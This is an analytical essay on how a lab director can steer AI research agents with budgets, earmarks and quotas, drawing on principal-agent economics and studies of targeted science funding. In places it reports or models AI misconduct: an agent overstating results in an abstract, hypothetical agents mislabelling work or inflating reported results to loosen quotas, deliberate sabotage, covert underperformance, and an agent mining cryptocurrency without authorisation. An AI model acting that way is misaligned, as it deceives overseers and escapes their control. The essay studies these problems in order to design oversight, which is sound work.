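With only two directions, a cap on A also guarantees B a minimum, since limiting A to 60 units leaves at least 40 for B. With three directions, a cap on A doesn't determine where the freed units go. Suppose the laboratory adds a direction C, on making models cheaper to run, with a branch value of 0.55. With a tenth of the budget left, the formula alone gives A 63 per cent of attempts, C 27 per cent and B 10 per cent. If the director caps A at 40 per cent and the formula divides the rest, C rises to 43 per cent and B only to 17. A director who wants more safety research should therefore reserve units for B rather than cap A.

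## How far can an agent redirect work inside its budget?

If the director reserves 80 units for B, the platform can hold them in B's account, but it can't ensure that the agents spend them on the research she had in mind. The agents still choose the questions and methods, divide the units between planning and testing, and decide when to stop. They also report which direction each job belongs to and write up the results. Any of these choices can redirect the research without breaking a limit.

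### What the agents still decide

An agent can redirect work most when it chooses the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a research agent one or two sentences about where to look and 12 hours to write a draft paper using a laptop. The assigned area was societal problems that researchers can study with open data. In one run, the agent studied how the placement of training points affects the number of small wetlands that a map recovers. In another, it studied how well published weather forecasts can be used to estimate the chance that several places pass a temperature threshold together. Funding set aside for "societal problems" would have covered either study.

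Once the agent has a question, it picks a method. Some language models consist of many sub-networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. If the experts don't all fit in fast memory, the computer loses time fetching them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper whose human researchers retrained the router to reuse recently selected experts. Qwen3.8-27B proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need next. In a second proposal, Qwen retrained the router, much as the human researchers had. The first proposal produces software around an existing model and the second a new model, but a budget for "faster models" covers both.

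The agent also decides how long to deliberate and when to stop. In five runs, Fujimura's agents spent between 8 and 12 per cent of their working time choosing a question and the rest answering it. In an early development run, an agent picked a variant of the birthday problem, a classic probability exercise, and finished in about 12 minutes, with a limit of three hours.

It can be hard to decide which research direction a job should count towards. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents collected training data for a language model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science. With data that Claude Opus 5 had chosen, one small model's score in medicine rose from 23.65 to 38.46 per cent. Part of that gain came from the model learning to end its answers with an option letter, which it had often failed to do, so data counted as medicine also trained it in how to take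 multiple-choice tests.

Finally, the agent describes its own results. One of Fujimura's agents tested whether satellite data processed by an AI model help match wetlands with similar water conditions. Its planned controls with scrambled data changed the result as much as the real data did. The agent still reported an improvement in the abstract, ignoring a rule it had written beforehand for qualifying such claims. After a second agent re-ran the study and objected, the first wrote that it had not established any gain from the data. A director who had read only the first draft might have given that line of work more money.

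### Earmarks and labels

Suppose a single agent controls all 100 units and would, if left alone, spend 40 on A and 60 on B. If the director earmarks 30 units for A, nothing changes, because the agent would already spend more than that. If she earmarks 60, the agent has to move 20 units from B to A. An earmark has an effect only when it exceeds what the agent would have spent anyway, much like a minimum share that software enforces only when a direction falls behind.

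Raising the earmark from 30 to 60 gives a directional control of 20/30, or 0.67. The ledger would show the earmark met in both cases. The director could run a month with no earmarks to find out whether the earmark had any effect.

Mislabelled work can undo an earmark that would otherwise change how the agent spends its budget. Suppose 70 units are earmarked for A and 30 for B, but 30 per cent of the work booked to A serves B. Then 21 of A's 70 units go to B, and the real split is 49 to 51. An agent that prefers to spend 40 units on A could meet an earmark of 60 and keep its preferred mix, as long as a third of the work it books to A serves B.

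Mislabelling may also run in both directions:

| Units booked to A | Units that serve A if 30% of A's work serves B | Units that serve A if 30% of each direction's work serves the other |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 49 | 58 |
| 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 20 | 14 | 38 |

When work is mislabelled in both directions, the errors cancel at an even split, so the director would again notice the problem only by changing her plan. If she cuts A's allocation from 50 units to 20, the work that serves A falls by 12 units instead of 30. Directional control is 1 − m − n, where m is the fraction of A's work that serves B and n is the fraction of B's work that serves A. It is 0.7 in the middle column and 0.4 in the last.

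### Where agents go when nobody assigns a topic

How much the director loses through these choices depends on which topics agents choose without direction. Zhong and colleagues gave agents running six language models the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared these with the papers people published in the same fields in 2026. Some agents were told only the definition of their field. Others also received a map of its most common tasks and methods, with the share of papers on each. A third group was assigned a topic, and a fourth was assigned a topic and could read earlier agents' proposals.

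For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the field of automated research, Zhong and colleagues collected as many proposals in each group as there were human papers (1,136), and counted how many different tasks and methods they covered:

| Source | Different tasks | Different methods | Different pairs of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers, 2026 | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents told only the field | 36 | 103 | 710 |
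| Agents given the map | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents given a topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents given a topic and earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

Agents told only the field worked on 36 kinds of task, while human researchers worked on 200. Showing the agents how crowded each direction was made almost no difference, but assigning them topics more than tripled their range. Adding agents did not help much either. When Zhong and colleagues made some groups up to 17 times larger, the overlap with human ideas levelled off far below the overlap among human papers. A director who wants agents to cover a field widely should probably assign topics rather than add money.

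Assigning a topic constrains an agent's method less than its choice of problem. With assigned topics, the DeepSeek agents matched human papers on the problem about 18 per cent as often as human papers matched one another. The figure was 10 per cent for the approach and 3 per cent for the detailed research plan. Llama 4 Scout, however, stayed near a third of the human level on all three. The six models did not include the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the agents wrote proposals without running any experiments.

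Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four companies to propose extensions of 102 papers in materials science and biology. On a scale where 1 means identical, ten answers from the same model about a materials paper had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for answers from different companies' models. After near-duplicates were discounted, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten hypotheses from ten models amounted to 3.6.

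Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent preprints, and 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses. Models that reason before answering covered a wider range of ideas than those that don't. But every model proposed null hypotheses (claims of no effect or no difference) less often than the human authors did. In direction B, some of the most useful hypotheses may be null ones, such as that a detector of unsafe behaviour does no better than chance.

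Agents differ more in the materials they pick, as the contrast between model families in RSIGym would suggest. Wang and colleagues measured how much the data sets chosen in different runs overlapped, from 0 for none in common to 1 for identical lists. The overlap was 0.24 between two runs of the same agent and 0.07 between runs of different agents. It was no higher when two runs were improving the same model, so the agents apparently did not adapt their choice of data to the model.

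The agents had instructions to improve all five subjects and could divide the training data among them as they liked. The average split across runs barely changed from round to round, but one Codex run put its entire final collection into code. One run of another agent, CheetahClaw, put over 80 per cent of its data into medicine in two rounds.

*A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes about ten thousand research agents that apply for grants through calls with budgets. No human acts between the opening of a call and the first project reports. The agents had been working on how to grow a model, but when a call named no direction, they proposed topics that had nothing to do with growth.

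### Habit, scores or aims of its own

An agent may leave the intended direction out of habit or poor judgement, because its scoring measure rewards something else, or because it has aims of its own. Assigning a topic or retraining the model should correct a habit, and changing the measure should correct a scoring problem. An agent with its own aims might keep pursuing them despite these changes, for instance by relabelling its work.

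There is good evidence for habit and poor judgement. The agents in *IdeaTaste* moved a long way when they were assigned topics, and showed no sign of resisting. Training can also broaden a model's ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, raised its coverage of seven kinds of research from 0.738 to 0.943 on a scale up to 1, equivalent to about 1.4 more kinds. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a separate model chose which candidate solutions an agent should run. With its help, agents matched in about 15 hours what the unaided agent achieved in 24, so the unaided agent must have spent a good part of its budget on weak candidates. Poor judgement could also explain why the agents in the Kirgis study dropped an instruction to keep exploring.

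Zhong and colleagues also had 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing who wrote them. The agents' proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the human papers averaged 71. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, at 47. This suggests that agents that depart from human research mostly choose weaker ideas rather than find neglected ones. But the reviewers may have been too conservative, because Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own.

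Fujimura revised the instructions over 13 development runs, and the results suggest that scoring and instructions redirect agents. When the instructions welcomed "problems of the AI era" and scored candidate questions on that criterion, 9 of 16 candidates from Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 of 11 from GPT-6 were about AI or its tools. Later the instructions named practitioners in computer science as the readers, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 11 candidates about computer systems and none about AI or research practice. After Fujimura replaced the mention of computer science with a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems. These were single runs, and other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, but the shifts are large.

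An agent can also draw research topics from the limits on its run. In one of those development runs, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, and the agent seems to have taken these ideas from the kinds of limits the run imposed. A director who caps storage tightly may therefore get research about storage. Fujimura later told the agents not to derive topics from their limits.

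Agents may also favour problems that are easy to measure. Fujimura's final instructions asked for a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check answers against. Although no agent could see another's run, all five listed the same set of satellite data as a promising technology and four used it. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI tools draw science towards measurable, data-rich problems. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers which found that AI adoption reduced the range of topics scientists study by 4.63 per cent.

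Evidence that agents pursue aims of their own in research is thin. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this tendency grew with capability. They tended to choose scientific and technical tasks over real estate ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would displease the person asking. By the fitted scores, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

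Preferences like these could matter in a laboratory, where somebody has to check labels by hand and report disappointing results. But the tasks came from everyday questions and professional work, so they don't show which research direction a model would favour. A stable preference for short chores could also be a habit from training. Preferences can also change with the character a model plays. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), an internal signal that predicts a model's choices ranked harmful tasks below harmless ones, and the order reversed when the model played an evil character.

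Current models do not appear to sabotage research of their own accord, though some have shown signs of covertly underperforming, according to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training, had used computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. In ordinary research, agents' habits and the way their work is scored explain most of the redirection observed so far, and a director can address both by assigning topics and revising the instructions.

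### What a ledger shows and what a reader has to find

Besides the ledger, Meng and colleagues had RSIGym's services store the data submitted to each training run and the logs of each test, whatever the agent itself reports. Some kinds of redirection show up in the charges, while others show up only in the stored data or to somebody who reads the work:

| Redirection | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| The agent stops early | The charges, as money left over |
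| The agent tests much more than it trains | The charges, which list each service separately |
| The agent puts nearly all its training data into one subject | The submitted data, even if every charge looks normal |
| The agent books work to the wrong direction | The submitted data, if somebody asks which question they serve |
| The agent keeps using the same kind of method | Many proposals read side by side |
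| The agent overstates its results | The records and code, checked against the write-up |

Catching overstatement takes a careful reader. In Fujimura's five runs, the reviewer was another AI system with access to all the records. It took between 20 and 73 minutes per study and reproduced every reported number. Its main objections concerned what the numbers meant. For example, one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions with different results, which a check of the arithmetic alone would have missed.

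Even a careful reader can miss repetition when reading proposals one at a time. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas may each look new against the literature and still follow a handful of templates. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a display that can help by grouping the keywords of an autonomous system's papers into themes and plotting how each theme's share changes. The system it examined moved its effort among themes in no fixed order and kept returning to old ones. Because the display relies on keywords, it would miss a safety paper whose experiments mainly improve capabilities.

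The director can check the labels by reading a random sample of jobs. If 30 per cent of the jobs booked to A serve B, and she reads 20 of A's jobs, she should find about six that serve B. Her estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a large problem from none. She would need to make each job's chance of being picked proportional to the units it used, because the budget is split by units, not jobs. The sample works only if the records show which question a job really served.

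## When does a budget control an agent whose aims differ from the human's?

The director can read a random sample of jobs to learn which question each one served. The sample won't show whether the agent passed over a better project, because only the agent saw the alternatives. Economists have studied this problem for decades in companies and governments. In their models, a principal, such as a company's headquarters, leaves a choice to a subordinate, such as a division manager, who is better informed but has different preferences. When the principal can't reward good choices with pay, it relies on rules about what the subordinate may choose and how much the subordinate may spend.

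These models apply to any subordinate with a steady preference that differs from the principal's, even if it isn't hostile. Such preferences include the habits that explain most of the redirection seen in research agents so far.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide, which they call formal authority, from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. In their model, a subordinate looks for a worthwhile project and proposes it, and the superior can also investigate the options herself. If she learns enough, she chooses the project she likes best. Otherwise she accepts the proposal, because the subordinate's favourite is still worth something to her and a project she picked blindly could do harm. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

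E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where E is the chance that she is well informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is, B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

Suppose that the director has time to understand one decision in ten, that the agent finds a project nine times in ten, and that its favourite is worth 60 per cent as much to her as her own favourite. She makes 10 per cent of the decisions, the agent makes 81 per cent, and no project goes ahead in the other 9 per cent. Although she could overrule the agent every time, she gets on average only 59 per cent of the value of her favourite project. If she understood half the decisions, she would get 77 per cent.

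A director's real authority shrinks as more agents report to her and as decisions become more urgent. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior spends less time investigating, and is more likely to approve blindly, when a product will soon be obsolete. They also mention that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives. A director is in a similar position if she first hears of a project when an agent asks for budget.

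A director who checks human subordinates less gets more effort from them, because people work harder when a superior is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company should give its managers more subordinates than they can supervise well, since an overloaded manager can't interfere much. Research agents may not respond this way. Their effort seems to depend mostly on their training, instructions and software, and it is unclear why an agent would work less hard because a person might reject its plan. If it wouldn't, a director who checks agents less saves time but gives up control without getting more effort in return.

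### Projects the director never sees

A director who can't investigate every option can still limit which projects the agent may choose. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study the case where the director can verify the characteristics of the chosen project but doesn't know which others were available. Suppose the agent always has project X, worth 1 to the director and 9 to itself, and sometimes also has project Y, worth 6 to the director and 4 to itself. If she allows any project with some value to her, the agent always picks X and she gets 1. If she requires a value of at least 3, the agent picks Y when it can and otherwise does nothing. The stricter rule is better for her if Y is available more than one time in six.

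Armstrong and Vickers prove a general version. If the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that would benefit her, and she should require more value from a project the more the agent likes it. In their motivating example, a regulator who cares equally about companies' profits and consumers may do better by approving only mergers that help consumers, because the companies already choose among possible mergers by profit.

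Under some technical conditions, the principal should also allow a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from, since one of them probably suits the principal. This result assumes that projects are independent. Research agents can propose hundreds of projects, but that number overstates how much choice they have, so the rules may not need to be as strict as it suggests. Bisht and colleagues found that ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about three distinct ones.

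The rule also depends on the director knowing as much as the agent about a project's prospects once she sees the proposal. She may know as much about a routine test, but the agent will often know more about a new research question.

### A quota over many decisions

A quota fixes how often the agent may choose each option, so the director doesn't have to judge any single project. Suppose a team can mark its requests as urgent and would like to mark them all. If the director knows that about a fifth of requests are urgent and lets the team mark only that many, the team does best to mark the urgent ones.

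Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turn this idea into a general method that needs no payments. People make claims about many decisions of the same kind, and their claims must occur in the proportions that the organiser expects. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss from not seeing people's true preferences becomes negligible as the number of independent decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the paper and confirmed that the fraction of false claims vanishes as the number of decisions grows.

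The laboratory's month is divided into many slots, each with room for one experiment. In every slot, the agent has one experiment for A and one for B, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees the values, and it treats B's experiment as worth 0.3 more than it is. Left alone, it picks A's experiment only when it is worth at least 0.3 more than B's, which happens with probability 0.7²/2, or 24.5 per cent. It picks B's about 75 per cent of the time.

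The agent chooses wrongly when A is ahead by less than 0.3. A lead of size d for A has probability density 1 − d, so the average loss per slot is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 0.3, which is 0.036. Always choosing the better experiment would yield 0.667 per slot on average, and the agent's choices yield 0.631.

Suppose the director caps B at half the slots. The agent's own gain from choosing B in a slot is B's lead over A plus 0.3. Because the 0.3 is the same in every slot, it doesn't change which slots the agent most wants to give to B. So the agent gives B the half where B's lead is largest, which are the slots where B is better. The cap removes the loss, even though the director has never seen the value of an experiment.

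*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that caps against a known bias come close to the best possible result when there are many independent decisions. If the director doesn't know which direction the agent favours, a cap on B alone won't help when the agent prefers A, but a quota of exactly half for each direction works whichever one the agent prefers. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looks for the rules that do best against the worst preferences the agent might have. Budgets and quotas can be among them, because they make every type of agent he considers behave as if it shared the principal's preferences.

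An exact half-and-half quota loses less per slot as the number of slots grows. With only two slots in the month, both may favour B, and the quota then forces the agent to run a worse experiment in one of them. The average loss with two slots is 0.05 per slot, which is more than the biased agent loses when left alone. The loss falls to 0.029 with four slots, 0.012 with ten, and about 0.001 with a hundred.

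### When the director has the wrong split

The 50 per cent cap worked because A and B were equally good on average. Suppose instead that every B experiment is worth 0.3 more than the director thinks, and that the agent is unbiased. Without the cap, the agent would make the best choice every time and pick B about 75 per cent of the time. The cap forces it to pick A in about a quarter of all slots even though B is better, which lowers the average value per slot by about 0.04.

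The agent makes the same free choices in both cases, slot by slot, so the director can't tell from them whether the agent is biased towards B or B is the better direction. If she imposes a quota, she replaces the agent's bias with her own error about the right split, and she gains if her error is smaller than the agent's bias. Halving an error from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the resulting loss to about a quarter.

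If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, she can limit the damage by choosing a cap between the extremes:

| Cap on B | Loss per slot if the agent is biased and the directions are equally good | Loss per slot if the agent is unbiased and B is better by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0 |
| 64% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.041 |

She could also make the limit gradual. Antić and Iaryczower, in *Beyond Delegation*, study policies whose effect depends on government funding. They find that the budget should fall more the further the chosen policy leans towards the agent's preferences. In the laboratory, the agent could use more than half the slots for B, but each extra B experiment would get fewer units.

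### A spending account and approval for large projects

A laboratory may have room for only two or three full training runs in a month, too few for a quota to work well. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) combines a limit on small projects with individual checks on large ones. In its model, a division manager benefits privately from every dollar the division spends and learns about projects that headquarters can't see. Headquarters can pay to audit a project and learn its quality.

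The best arrangement gives the manager a spending account, which headquarters tops up over time. The manager pays for projects below a certain size from the account without asking. The manager can pass a larger project to headquarters, which audits it. If the audit confirms that the project deserves an investment above the threshold, headquarters pays for all of it and deducts nothing from the account. Otherwise, headquarters empties the account.

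The account works because money spent now isn't available later, so a manager who likes to spend still has a reason to save it for better projects. A large project would drain the account and leave later good projects unfunded, and beyond a certain size that costs headquarters more than an audit. Headquarters should therefore audit large projects even when the account could pay for them.

Companies use similar arrangements. Malenko cites a survey of 115 firms in which 97 per cent had formal thresholds for central approval and an estimated 40 per cent of capital spending went ahead without that approval.

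A laboratory could apply the same rule to research agents, letting them run small experiments freely but having the director approve any experiment above a set amount of compute. Suppose the agents want to run two training runs of 30 units each and 40 tests of one unit each. With a threshold of 10 units, the director reviews only 2 of the 42 experiments, but those two use 60 of the 100 units.

An agent could avoid review by splitting a large run into pieces below the threshold. Malenko treats each project as a single item, so splitting doesn't arise in his model, but his way of funding large projects would discourage it. If the director funds approved runs from a separate reserve, an agent with 50 units still has 50 after an approved 30-unit run, but only 20 if it splits the run. A rule that requires sign-off but deducts the run from the agent's budget either way doesn't give the agent this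 reason to request review.

The threshold leaves a gap because an experiment's size is a poor guide to how much it will affect the direction of the research. Theoretical work and tests on small models use little compute, so an agent could change the question in a series of small jobs that nobody reviews. A quota on small jobs would partly close this gap. The director would also need enough time to review the large requests, or she would approve them blindly.

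Checks may also be unreliable. Malenko extends the model to a cheaper audit that sometimes reveals nothing. When such an audit of a larger project is inconclusive, headquarters pays part of the project's cost and the manager pays the rest from the account. A director who can't fully judge a 30-unit run could likewise count, say, 10 of those units against the agent's budget, which would discourage weak requests.

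Work by Halac shows that a threshold with an option to request an audit is best when audits cost little. When they cost more, the principal may do better to audit only intermediate requests, provided she can commit to outcomes that look inefficient after the audit.

The laboratory's budget resets to 100 units each month, and people who lose what they don't spend may waste it at the end of the period. *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) finds that an organisation should let them carry over at least a share of the unused funds and, in most cases, audit only large spending. Research agents have more often left money unspent, so they may need this protection less.

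A lead agent that buys work from helper agents adds another layer of delegation. Vaidya (2025) studies a principal who deals with an agent through an informed delegate, and shows that a delegate inclined to overspend should have full flexibility as long as its expected spending stays under a cap. The director could likewise let the lead agent choose its own helpers, provided their expected cost stays under the cap.

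### How well research agents fit these models

The quota example assumes that the agent plans its use of B across the whole month. If it instead decides slot by slot, still favouring B by 0.3, it uses up B's half of the slots after about two thirds of the month and then has to run A in every remaining slot, even when B is far better. The average loss is 0.08 per slot, more than twice the loss with no cap. The risk of running out early is real, since the GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the Kirgis study spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days of a six-day project. A director can reduce this risk by setting weekly quotas, provided each week contains enough decisions for a quota to work.

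The example also assumes that the agent's bias is the same in every slot. Suppose the agent favours whichever experiment is easier to measure, and that this is B in half the slots and A in the other half. It then chooses B half the time without any quota, so the quota changes nothing and the agent still loses 0.036 per slot. A preference that depends on the prompt, or on the character the model is playing, could have the same effect. An agent that wanted the research to fail could meet the quota by giving B exactly the slots where A is better, which would lose 0.333 per slot.

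Running many copies of one model doesn't by itself defeat a quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that their method resists manipulation by groups acting together. But the method needs decisions whose values are independent. If a new technique makes every B experiment better this month, the hundred slots behave more like one large decision, and a fixed quota makes the laboratory worse off in all of them. Copies of one model may also share a mistaken belief about B, in which case asking more of them adds little information.

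Research agents have no salary or career, but this matters less than it might seem. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the subordinate doesn't respond to pay, and Malenko's arrangement disciplines the manager mainly through the account. However, that arrangement relies on a manager who wants to spend and cares about later projects. The Kirgis agents that finished with more than half their money left don't seem eager to spend. An agent whose run ends before the next project may also have no reason to save units for it. The account would still cap its spending, but it might do little to improve its choices.

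Cheap records help the director. In Malenko's model, cheaper audits lead headquarters to check more projects and top up the division's account more slowly, because more of the division's money comes through approved projects. A platform such as RSIGym records every training job at almost no extra cost. But unlike Malenko's audit, which reveals how good a project is, a log shows only what the agent ran, so somebody still has to judge whether the experiment was worth the budget units it used.

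### Learning about projects from the agent

To set a quota or approve a large run, the director needs to know how promising A and B are, and she learns this mostly from the agents' reports. Suppose she raises B's cap whenever B's reported results look better. An agent that favours B can add 0.3 to every B result it reports, and she will eventually raise the cap to about 75 per cent, where it no longer restricts the agent. She can't detect this from the reports alone, because an honest agent would send her the same numbers if B really were that much better.

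A director who keeps the right to decide may hear less from the agent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who helps the superior investigate makes it more likely that she will overrule it. The subordinate gains from helping only if her favourite project is worth more to it than the chance of getting its own. If an agent finds its own favourite nine times in ten, it will help the director only if her favourite is worth more than 90 per cent as much to it as its own. When their aims are far apart, a subordinate with the final say may therefore share more than one who can be overruled. Logs help because the director can read them without the agent's cooperation, although they don't show which projects the agent considered and rejected.

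The director can also require evidence before she approves a project. Aghion and Tirole point out that when a subordinate can prove facts about a project, even an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the possibility that it is harmful has been ruled out. Before approving a large training run, the director could ask for a small pilot that someone else can repeat.

To find out whether B is better, she needs results that don't depend on the agent's own claims. She could pick 25 slots at random, run both experiments in each, and have somebody else score them. If B is better by 0.3, its average lead should be near 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.08, so she could easily distinguish it from zero. The test requires 25 extra experiments. However, the agent still wrote both proposals, and it could make B look better by proposing weak experiments for A. To guard against that, she would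 need some of the A experiments to come from another source, such as a person or a different model.

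## Does targeted funding change what human scientists study?

Studies of human scientists provide the best evidence on how well money steers researchers who have their own preferences. Governments pay for most basic research and often let scientists choose their projects, but they also reserve money for topics they want studied. Economists have compared what scientists worked on before and after governments offered this targeted funding, which comes close to measuring how well funders can steer people's research.

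### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists propose their own ideas. In a targeted call, the NIH sets aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, though the NIH tends to broaden the request. For example, after the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress named the virus in a spending bill, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against selected pathogens.

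Myers's data contain about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a funding call. The scientist applied in about one in 1,800 of them. For each pair, an algorithm scored how closely the scientist's published papers resembled the text of the call, giving more weight to rare topics. Myers then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer, allowing for the expected number of competitors. Dividing the effect of similarity by the effect of money gives the extra money needed to offset a given drop in similarity.

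A scientist would be about as willing to pursue a project of average similarity to their past work as one that was a standard deviation closer but paid a quarter as much. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reprints the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, puts the cost of moving a scientist by one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. These moves are small and would keep a virologist within virology. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers gives three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart: a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

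In an article for general readers, Myers (2019) estimated that it takes roughly $4 million in expected funding to change a scientist's work by 30 per cent. That is more than any common type of NIH grant pays, and more than a typical funding call sets aside for all its winners combined. Changes of that size are still common in the data, so scientists presumably often change topic for reasons other than the money in a call.

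The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists responded to larger sums, but similarity to a call had a much greater effect. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Changing topics is expensive partly because a single piece of lab equipment often costs more than $100,000, and partly because scientists have specialised knowledge and like certain kinds of work. The estimated cost may be too high. If the NIH issues calls for topics that scientists have avoided, some of the money compensates them for working on an unattractive topic rather than for moving away from their past work. Myers also finds that the extra cost may be worth paying, because more productive scientists tend to pursue the targeted grants.

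### How long the change lasts

To find out whether scientists who won targeted grants then did different research, Myers compared applicants whose proposals reviewers had rated equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both differences faded after four to five years.

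The evidence from Europe is weaker still. Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, comparing grant winners, rejected applicants, and similar scientists in the same fields who did not apply. Applicants moved closer to the topic of the call than non-applicants did, but winners moved no further than rejected applicants. Winning a grant therefore seems to have had little effect on what scientists studied. Writing a proposal may have changed the applicants' plans, or they may already have been heading for the topic. The study differs from Myers's in funder, country and method, so it is hard to say why only Myers found an effect of winning.

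In *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) followed scientists in Norway and Switzerland before, during and after targeted grants, and compared them with scientists funded to pursue their own ideas. Scientific topics shift all the time, so the comparison helps separate the effect of targeted grants from changes that would have happened anyway. The study concluded that targeted calls do not change what scientists study in the longer term, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*. British evidence is consistent with a short-lived effect. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen matched 10,475 recipients of the two types of grant in physics, engineering and bioscience. *Specialisation and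 experience of research teams* (2026) cites their study, along with those of Myers and of Mancuso and Broström, as evidence that targeted money can temporarily change what researchers study.

Funders may overestimate their influence if they look only at the projects they approve. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of health projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the papers those projects produced. Changes in funding priorities clearly altered the descriptions but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Scientists may write proposals to suit the call and then do research closer to what they know, or some of the promised work may turn out to be biologically impossible.

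A funder can also change how researchers describe their work even when it doesn't fund them. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examines economists after the US government banned certain words from federal grant documents and agency communications. The ban did not cover working papers, and federal agencies fund little economics. Even so, economists used the flagged terms less, including in papers that acknowledged no federal money, which the study interprets as self-censorship. But the study does not count papers on the affected topics independently of the flagged words, so some economists may have kept studying the same questions under different terms.

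### What a move does to the quality of the work

Scientists have good reason to resist moving far from their own field, because such work tends to have less impact. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each new paper or patent lay from its authors' earlier work. They covered 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million US patents granted between 1985 and 2015 (Nature Asia, 2025). The further researchers moved, the more trouble they had publishing, the fewer citations they received and the less often they produced a paper in the most-cited 5 per cent. This penalty appeared across fields, career stages and types of funding.

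The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of whether urgent demand could remove the penalty for changing topics. Many scientists switched to studying the virus, and papers about it had unusually high impact overall. Among those papers, impact still fell steeply the further the scientists had moved from their earlier work. A director of human scientists who moves a specialist from A to B should therefore expect less from the same spending, at least at first. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* cites an earlier conclusion that the most effective way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it. That advice is little help when hardly anyone works on the topic, which is often why a funder makes a targeted call.

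### Longer grants and more freedom

A funder can change the terms of a grant instead of choosing its topic. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares US life scientists funded under two sets of terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, gives its investigators great freedom to experiment, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. NIH grant holders face short review cycles, promise defined results in advance and can lose their funding if a project fails. Because HHMI picks outstanding scientists, a plain comparison would mostly reflect that selection. The study therefore compares changes in the HHMI investigators' work over time with changes in the work of similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, weighted to resemble the HHMI group.

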